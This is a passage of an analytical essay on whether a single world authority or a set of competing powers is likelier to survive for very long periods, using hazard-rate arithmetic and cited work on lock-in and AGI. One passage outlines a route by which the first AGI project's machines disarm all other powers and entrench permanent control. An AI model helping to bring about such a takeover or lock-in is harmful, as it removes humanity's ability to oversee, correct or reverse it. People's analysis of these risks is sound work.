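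But rebuilding needn't be quick. Suppose each fallen rival has a 10 percent chance per decade of recovering, as long as any other survives. Without the shared shock, the group has about a 95 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, although after the early decades half its members are in ruins on average.

Rebuilding is impossible after a shock that leaves no survivors. If half of those shocks instead spared one rival, which then restored the rest, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 37 to about 61 percent. The competitive order therefore has an advantage in recovery, as long as at least one member is far enough away, or different enough, to escape the shock.

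### What a falling hazard rate requires

If the chance of failure in each period, h, is constant and above zero, failure is eventually certain, because the chance of surviving n periods, (1 − h)ⁿ, approaches zero as n grows. Jebari and Adler take Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century and show that, repeated every century, it would mean an 84 percent risk over 1,000 years. With a risk 20 times smaller per century, the 1,000-year risk would be only 8 percent, but failure would still be almost certain over 100,000 years.

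Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that surviving forever is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future periods is finite. The table compares three orders that each face a 10 percent risk in their first century.

| Risk in century n | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 35% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| **10%/n** | 74% | 37% | 0 |
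| **10%/n²** | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government extending its hold on power in stages, such as 10 years, then 20 more, then 40. If each stage had a 5 percent chance of failing, the government would have about a 70 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 42 percent chance of lasting a million, but it would still fail eventually. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved at each stage, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 90 percent. Lasting for ever therefore requires each stage to be safer than the last, as well as longer.

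Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that risk might keep falling because, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they will give up more of it for safety. In their model the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society takes. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society cuts x by 40 percent, consumption still rises by 20 percent while the hazard rate falls by 28 percent. If society did this at every doubling and technology grew steadily, total risk would be finite.

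The model assumes that a single planner makes this choice, so it fits a singleton better than it fits rivals who would each like the others to pay for safety. But a singleton that halted technological development to protect itself would also hold its hazard rate at the current level. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive. Stopping could be safer if the danger came from developing new technologies rather than from existing ones.

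Rivals could lower their risk by adding just a few members. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. If each copy had a 10 percent risk of failing per decade, nine copies after 10 million years and 13 after 10 billion would meet this requirement, but only if copies failed independently and nothing threatened them all.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, contrasts this method, being many, with being smart. Suppose acting on odd-numbered turns is safe, except on odd multiples of 999, when it is fatal. A single system that has learned only the simple rule succeeds 499 times and dies on the 500th. A varied population probably includes some members that skip turn 999, and they can replace the dead. A singleton would have to work out the exception before reaching that turn. Eubanks thinks both methods can work but that being many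 is more robust.

Eubanks also thinks a single system would have to modify itself to keep learning, and might drop its own rule against self-destruction in the process. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, implies that no general procedure can determine for every such system whether this will happen. Eubanks accepts that engineers might still prove a particular design safe. He then lowers a single system's odds of survival by a "complexity tax", based on the chance that a randomly generated program stops. That step is weak, because nobody would design a world government at random.

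Learning therefore favours a singleton if it can keep finding its own mistakes, but surviving for a long time wouldn't prove that it had found them. Suppose half of all possible singletons have a yearly risk of 0.19 percent and half have 0.01 percent, and nobody knows which kind exists. The average risk is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 53 percent, compared with 37 percent if every singleton had the average risk. If the singleton lasts that long, the best estimate of its yearly risk falls to about 0.04 percent even though it has learned nothing, just as the average risk among firms can fall when weak ones disappear. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits the general result to Vaupel and Yashin (1985).

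### When a singleton survives with bad goals

A low hazard rate is valuable only if the order that survives is worth preserving. Suppose a singleton that learns has a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 37 percent for the ten rivals. If every surviving competitive world were acceptable, the singleton would need more than a 41 percent chance of having acceptable goals (0.37/0.9) to be the better choice. If only 70 percent of surviving competitive worlds were acceptable, the threshold would fall to 29 percent.

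Forethought gives reasons to expect a world dictator to do badly. People who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing moral view. A dictator who could design the next generation's preferences might not even need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Such a regime would have a very low hazard rate, which counts against it because its fall might be the only way for people to get something better. The possibility of bad goals is therefore a reason to prefer a competitive world, and a stronger reason the more durable the singleton would be.

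### Threats that would defeat any agency

Some dangers might be unavoidable whether the world has one authority or many. Besides the heat death of the universe and the decay of the vacuum, Technically Exists lists a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears everything apart, and a "Big Crunch", in which the universe collapses. Threats that an agency could cause, such as engineered plagues and wars, are not on the list because the agency could also refrain, which makes them avoidable.

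Such threats limit how long either order can last, without changing which is safer. No amount of learning would bring an order's hazard rate down to zero, and spreading out doesn't remove the limit either. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that copies can't spread faster than light and that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information. These limits hardly matter over 1,000 years, but they undermine any claim that an order could last for ever.

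### Easier to enter than to leave

The comparison so far assumes that neither order changes, but a competitive world can become a singleton. One power may conquer the others, or the powers may unite by treaty. Bostrom adds that it could also happen if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. A disaster could speed up the process, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. After a collapse, a lone survivor that restored its nine fallen rivals might also decide to keep governing them.

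Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a faster route. The first project to build AGI decides whom the machines obey. If the machines then improve very quickly, the project might be able to disarm every other power and stop anyone else from building machines as capable. The project would then choose whether to give power back.

There are fewer ways to get from a singleton back to a competitive world than the other way round. The top agency must give up its supremacy or lose it to opponents it was supposed to be able to defeat. Past empires often broke up, but they had foreign enemies and mortal rulers. Forethought recommends that governments run such a project under a temporary agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It isn't clear who could enforce that commitment against a body stronger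 than everyone else. If lock-in escape velocity applies, a ten-year term might be long enough for that body to guarantee itself another.

Even a small chance each century that the world becomes a singleton adds up if the change is never reversed. A technology that made defence much easier than attack could lower the yearly risk of conquest. Without such a technology, the long-term choice is mostly between having a singleton now and having one later.

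Waiting to create a singleton keeps both options open, but only if people survive the wait. Suppose rivals have a 10 percent chance of destroying everything in the next century. A singleton would never fail, but if people create it now, there is a 40 percent chance that it will have bad goals. Creating it now therefore gives a 60 percent chance of a good outcome. If a century of study would reduce the chance of bad goals to 25 percent, waiting gives 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68 percent. If study would reduce it only to 35 percent, waiting gives about 59 percent, which is slightly worse than creating the singleton now.
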